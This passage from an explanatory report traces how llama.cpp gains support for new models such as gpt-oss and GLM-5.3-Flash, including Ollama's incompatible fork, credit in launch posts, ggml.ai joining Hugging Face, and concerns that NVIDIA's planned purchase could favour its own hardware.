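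That guide appeared about two weeks after the launch. Willison recommended it in *llama.cpp guide* on 19 August. By then, the Homebrew package worked. He got about 82 tokens per second from gpt-oss-20b on a MacBook Pro with 64 GB. On launch day he had measured 39 and 55 in LM Studio, though with different prompts and settings. The guide still had only a placeholder for the commands to run the larger model on smaller NVIDIA cards.

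Support through SYCL, the backend for Intel's graphics processors, took longest. The launch code had versions of the new operations for CUDA, Metal and Vulkan, but for SYCL it only corrected the check that tells ggml whether the backend can handle MXFP4. The missing operations, including `add_id`, `swiglu_oai` and multiplication with MXFP4 weights, arrived in December 2025, as NewReleases' *github ggml-org/llama.cpp b7406* records. In the meantime, Intel users could try Vulkan, and one reported in the guide's discussion that the model ran that way on an Intel laptop.

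### Ollama's incompatible version

For several days after the launch, Ollama could run its own copy of gpt-oss but not the GGUF files that everyone else was using. Users who downloaded Unsloth's version got an error, as kwangtek's *ollama load error* thread on Hugging Face shows. Every tensor in a GGUF file carries a number for its storage format, and llama.cpp had assigned 39 to MXFP4. An error log in indigodaddy's *gguf Model Fails to Run Due to Dependency Issues* indicates that Ollama rejected an expert tensor because it had no format with that number.

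In an explanation that a user copied into kwangtek's thread, Gerganov said that Ollama's developers had made their own version of ggml before the launch to support gpt-oss and "did not coordinate the changes" with ggml's maintainers. He called this version "significantly slower" and incompatible with most gpt-oss files. He added sarcastically that it had at least let Ollama announce support on the first day and appear in the major launch posts. He predicted that Ollama would soon discard its version and copy the one in ggml.

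Ollama's launch post, *OpenAI gpt-oss* (2025), presents the separate code as a feature: the company had written new MXFP4 routines for its own engine and worked with OpenAI to compare them with the reference implementations. Ollama's developers gave much the same answer when Gerganov criticized their code. That answer addresses whether the output was correct, which he had not disputed in the comment about the files, but does not explain the incompatibility. The accounts also conflict on speed. NVIDIA's launch post called Ollama "fully optimized" for its consumer cards, while Gerganov's comment included no measurements.

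Ollama's next steps support his account of the cause. After it updated its llama.cpp code in version 0.11.5, a user in the thread reported that Unsloth's files now worked. Another participant later wrote that they had just moved their entire model collection to llama-swap, a tool that manages models for llama.cpp's own server.

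## Who does the preparation and who controls the project

The launch code for Qwen, Gemma and gpt-oss came from a few people with different employers, including JJJYmmm, who has links to Alibaba, and Xuan Son Nguyen (ngxson) of Hugging Face. Volunteers write much of the rest, and hardware companies mostly work on making the code faster.

### The division of labour

llama.cpp's list of pull requests from 9 February 2026 shows the mix on an ordinary day. About four hours before JJJYmmm submitted Qwen3.5, Nguyen proposed support for a new design in the GLM family, which comes from the Chinese company Z.ai. A contributor called superm1 had a workaround for some AMD graphics chips, and other people were correcting typos and updating Python code.

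Some people have moved from one group to another. Nguyen, for example, recalls finding llama.cpp in early 2023 as a final-year student, in a personal account published by Hugging Face (2026). Nguyen now works for Hugging Face and also reviews other people's model support.

Each group has its own reasons to help. Model developers reach people who would never rent a server, and avoid blame for faults in someone else's code. Hugging Face gets visitors, because most converted files are on its site. Volunteers usually want to run the model themselves. NVIDIA sells graphics cards, and in August 2026 it advertised a video model as running 22 times faster on its RTX 5090 than on Apple's M3 Ultra. It also develops models, and worked with llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and LM Studio on the release of its Nemotron 3.5 Lightning.

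The maintainers have to review each contribution and keep it working, even if its author leaves. llama.cpp gained dozens of architectures between April and October 2026, and a change to shared code can break any of them. One contributor wrote in September that reviews sometimes arrived within five minutes, and that maintainers ignored the many poor AI-written submissions from newcomers.

In a comment that Willison (2026) quotes, Gerganov wrote that local models often work badly with coding agents partly because nobody is responsible for the whole path from a user's request to the model's answer. Different parties develop the components, he wrote, so what a user sees is "with very high probability still broken in some subtle way".

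### GLM-5.3-Flash: a launch that nobody arranged

Z.ai's models have often depended on other people for llama.cpp support. sammcj opened a pull request for the newly released GLM 4.5 on 29 July 2025, and a maintainer merged it six days later. ddh0 (2026) opened one for GLM-4.7-Flash, *support Glm4MoeLite*, which two maintainers approved on 19 January.

The first version of the code in Nguyen's pull request of 9 February did not use the new GLM design's indexer, which selects the parts of the text that the model should attend to. Nguyen warned that quality would be "suboptimal", according to loci-dev's copy of the description, *UPSTREAM PR #19460*. The converter saved the indexer's weights, so users would not have to convert the model again when the missing code arrived.

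GLM-5.3-Flash, from August 2026, was much harder. It has 320 billion parameters, and 34 of its 45 main layers keep a running summary of the text, as most layers in Qwen3-Next do. vcruz305 warned in *GLM 5.3 Flash GGUF* that anyone who treated the model as a renamed GLM-5.2 would convert the other 11 layers correctly but lose these 34. vcruz305 tried the converter on a five-layer toy model before running it on the real one, which takes up 598 GiB at 16 bits.

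Z.ai's model card listed four programs that could run the model, but not llama.cpp. Contributors opened three competing pull requests, numbered 27752, 27754 and 27773. Unsloth published its own branch, and vcruz305 added multi-token prediction to a separate copy of Unsloth's code. All three pull requests could load vcruz305's files, but only vcruz305's copy could use multi-token prediction.

Users therefore had to choose between unfinished versions. AesSedai offered five sizes in *GLM 5.3 Flash GGUF*, labelled work in progress because they needed an unmerged pull request. Classmethod's *I tested the practical boundary by running 320B GLM-5.3-Flash* describes building Unsloth's branch for a DGX Spark, a small NVIDIA computer with 121 GiB of usable memory. A 3-bit version left only 1 GiB free and produced about 15 tokens per second. Users also had to know which code to compile for the converted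 files. *GLM-5.3-Flash · NVFP4*, on the same site as those files, said that no GGUF existed because llama.cpp did not support the architecture.

Official support had gaps too. vLLM was on Z.ai's list, but it did not work on the DGX Spark's chip until outside developers fixed two faults.

Competing attempts can expose errors, since people can compare the results. But several contributors end up solving the same problem, and the maintainers have to read all the solutions and reject most of them. Z.ai could have avoided much of this by giving one contributor the weights early, as Alibaba did for Qwen3.5. Z.ai may have seen little reason to, because few people own a machine that can hold the model. AesSedai's smallest version takes 106 GiB, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is 33% higher than the original's.

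### Credit in launch announcements

OpenAI named llama.cpp in its gpt-oss announcement, but Google did not name it in the Gemma 3 announcement. *Introducing Gemma 3* (Farabet and Warkentin, 2025) lists nine tools, including Ollama, Unsloth and Gemma.cpp, Google's own C++ program. Ollama relied on ggml, and llama.cpp's own Gemma 3 code appeared at the launch, so the omission gave readers a poor idea of who had done the work. Google later included llama.cpp among the supported tools in its developer guide for Gemma 3n, published in June 2025.

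Credit matters partly because many people install whatever a model's announcement recommends. A reader of the Gemma 3 post would probably have tried Ollama and might never have heard of llama.cpp. Gerganov's sarcasm about Ollama's place in the gpt-oss launch posts suggests he had noticed this.

These lists are also an unreliable guide to compatibility. Z.ai's card for GLM-5.3-Flash omitted llama.cpp, which could not yet run the model, but Alibaba's card for Qwen3.8-27B also omitted it, even though llama.cpp could run that model.

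### ggml.ai joins Hugging Face

On 20 February 2026 the small team at Gerganov's company, ggml.ai, joined Hugging Face, which already employed two core llama.cpp contributors, "Son and Alek", according to Hugging Face's *GGML and llama.cpp join HF* (2026). As a result, more of the people who review and merge launch code had the same employer.

Hugging Face promised that Gerganov's team would keep working full time on llama.cpp and stay in control of its technical direction. It also promised long-term resources, which a small company could not guarantee. It planned to automate almost all of the step from a new model's definition in its transformers library to a working version in llama.cpp.

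That last plan would make the biggest difference to day-zero support. Developers usually write a transformers version before release, so llama.cpp could support the model at nearly the same time. Six months later, contributors were writing the graph and converter for GLM-5.3-Flash by hand, so the plan was still far from complete, at least for unfamiliar designs.

### NVIDIA agrees to buy Hugging Face

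On 3 September 2026 NVIDIA agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to employees as an incentive to stay, according to secwatch.observer's *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026). Employees would receive their share in equity, so any llama.cpp maintainers who receive it would have a personal stake in NVIDIA's success.

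NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face had not closed by 4 December 2026. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reports that the companies still expect to complete it in the first half of 2027, if regulators approve. According to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (October 2026), the US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let NVIDIA "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use Hugging Face to hurt rivals. The department was already investigating how NVIDIA sells its chips.

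Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, promised that Hugging Face would remain open to every model builder and keep supporting other companies' chips. He also wrote that developers would not need NVIDIA hardware to build on the platform or deploy models through it. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026) notes that NVIDIA's securities filing includes the other promises but not this last one. A promise that depends on one executive is fairly weak, and Huang was out of his post from 12 November until 1 December.

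Huang's announcement does not mention llama.cpp. Gerganov discussed the project in a post on X, where he called being hardware-agnostic one of its most important qualities. He wrote that development of all backends would continue as usual, "driven and shaped by the community". He also welcomed the deal and said that NVIDIA's engineers had contributed code for more than a year and that the company had supplied hardware for testing. His statement is more specific than Huang's, but after the sale he would work for a company that NVIDIA owns.

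### Could NVIDIA favour its own hardware?

NVIDIA could gain an advantage without removing anything, by assigning more engineers to CUDA and leaving the other backends to catch up after each launch. Owners of AMD, Apple or Intel hardware would then wait longer, as users of the SYCL backend did with gpt-oss long before the deal.

Early access to competitors' models is a separate concern. Nguyen prepared Gemma 4 support before Google announced the model. If the sale goes through, a similar arrangement would give an unreleased Google model to someone at a subsidiary of NVIDIA, whose chips compete with Google's TPUs. In *Nvidia confirms $12.9B acquisition of AI hosting platform Hugging Face* (Deutscher, 2026), Forrester analyst Naveen Chhabra describes a milder advantage. He expects NVIDIA to see which models and architectures are becoming popular on the platform weeks before the wider technology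 press does.

NVIDIA already sees some models early, however. OpenAI worked with both NVIDIA and AMD before launching gpt-oss, and NVIDIA had optimized Gemma 3 by the day Google released it. In those cases the developer chose to involve NVIDIA. After the sale, a developer that wanted to keep a design from NVIDIA would also have to keep it from the llama.cpp maintainers at Hugging Face. It could write the code itself, but having those maintainers review it privately could expose the design to NVIDIA.

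Defenders of the project point out that its MIT licence lets anyone copy, change and distribute the code, and people often do. The day after Gemma 4 launched, a user called Wowfunhappy merged the new code into a personal copy that works with CUDA 7.5, which dates from 2015, as a commit linked from llama.cpp's Gemma 4 pull request shows. But Wowfunhappy took the Gemma 4 support from the main project. If the main project neglected a backend, the maintainers of a copy would have to write the missing code themselves for every new model. The licence also doesn't cover Hugging Face's servers, where llama.cpp's usual download command gets its files.

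The other backends have their own contributors, but the code is not cleanly divided by company. NVIDIA's Jeff Bolz has worked on the Vulkan backend, which also runs on AMD and Intel cards. The AMD backend reuses much of the CUDA code, which is probably why superm1's AMD fix was labelled "Nvidia GPU". Improvements to the CUDA code can therefore help AMD users, but they also depend on code that NVIDIA's engineers tune for different chips.

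Open sabotage of rival backends seems unlikely, since anyone could see it in the public code. Slower launch support is a more realistic risk, because it could result from ordinary staffing decisions. Given what happened with SYCL, late support on one backend would not prove favouritism, so observers need to compare the periods before and after the sale. llama.cpp's releases page from June 2026 is one starting point.

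| What to compare | Before the sale | What would suggest favouritism |
|---|---|---|
| New operations at launch | gpt-oss had them for CUDA, Metal and Vulkan on the first day | Metal and Vulkan regularly get them weeks after CUDA |
| Packaged builds | Linux packages existed for AMD and Intel hardware but not for CUDA | Packages for rival hardware disappear or fall behind |
| Review times | Maintainers answered some pull requests within minutes | Finished code for rival hardware waits longer than similar CUDA code |
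| Preview weights | Developers chose which hardware makers saw a model early | NVIDIA's backend engineers get weights through Hugging Face that AMD's and Intel's do not |

Review times would be the most telling of these, because maintainers are responsible for finished code that sits unreviewed. Late operations or missing packages could also mean that Intel or AMD had reduced its own contributions. For the platform itself, Inside the Suits proposes checking one year after the sale closes whether people can still upload, download and serve models built for AMD or Intel chips on equal terms.
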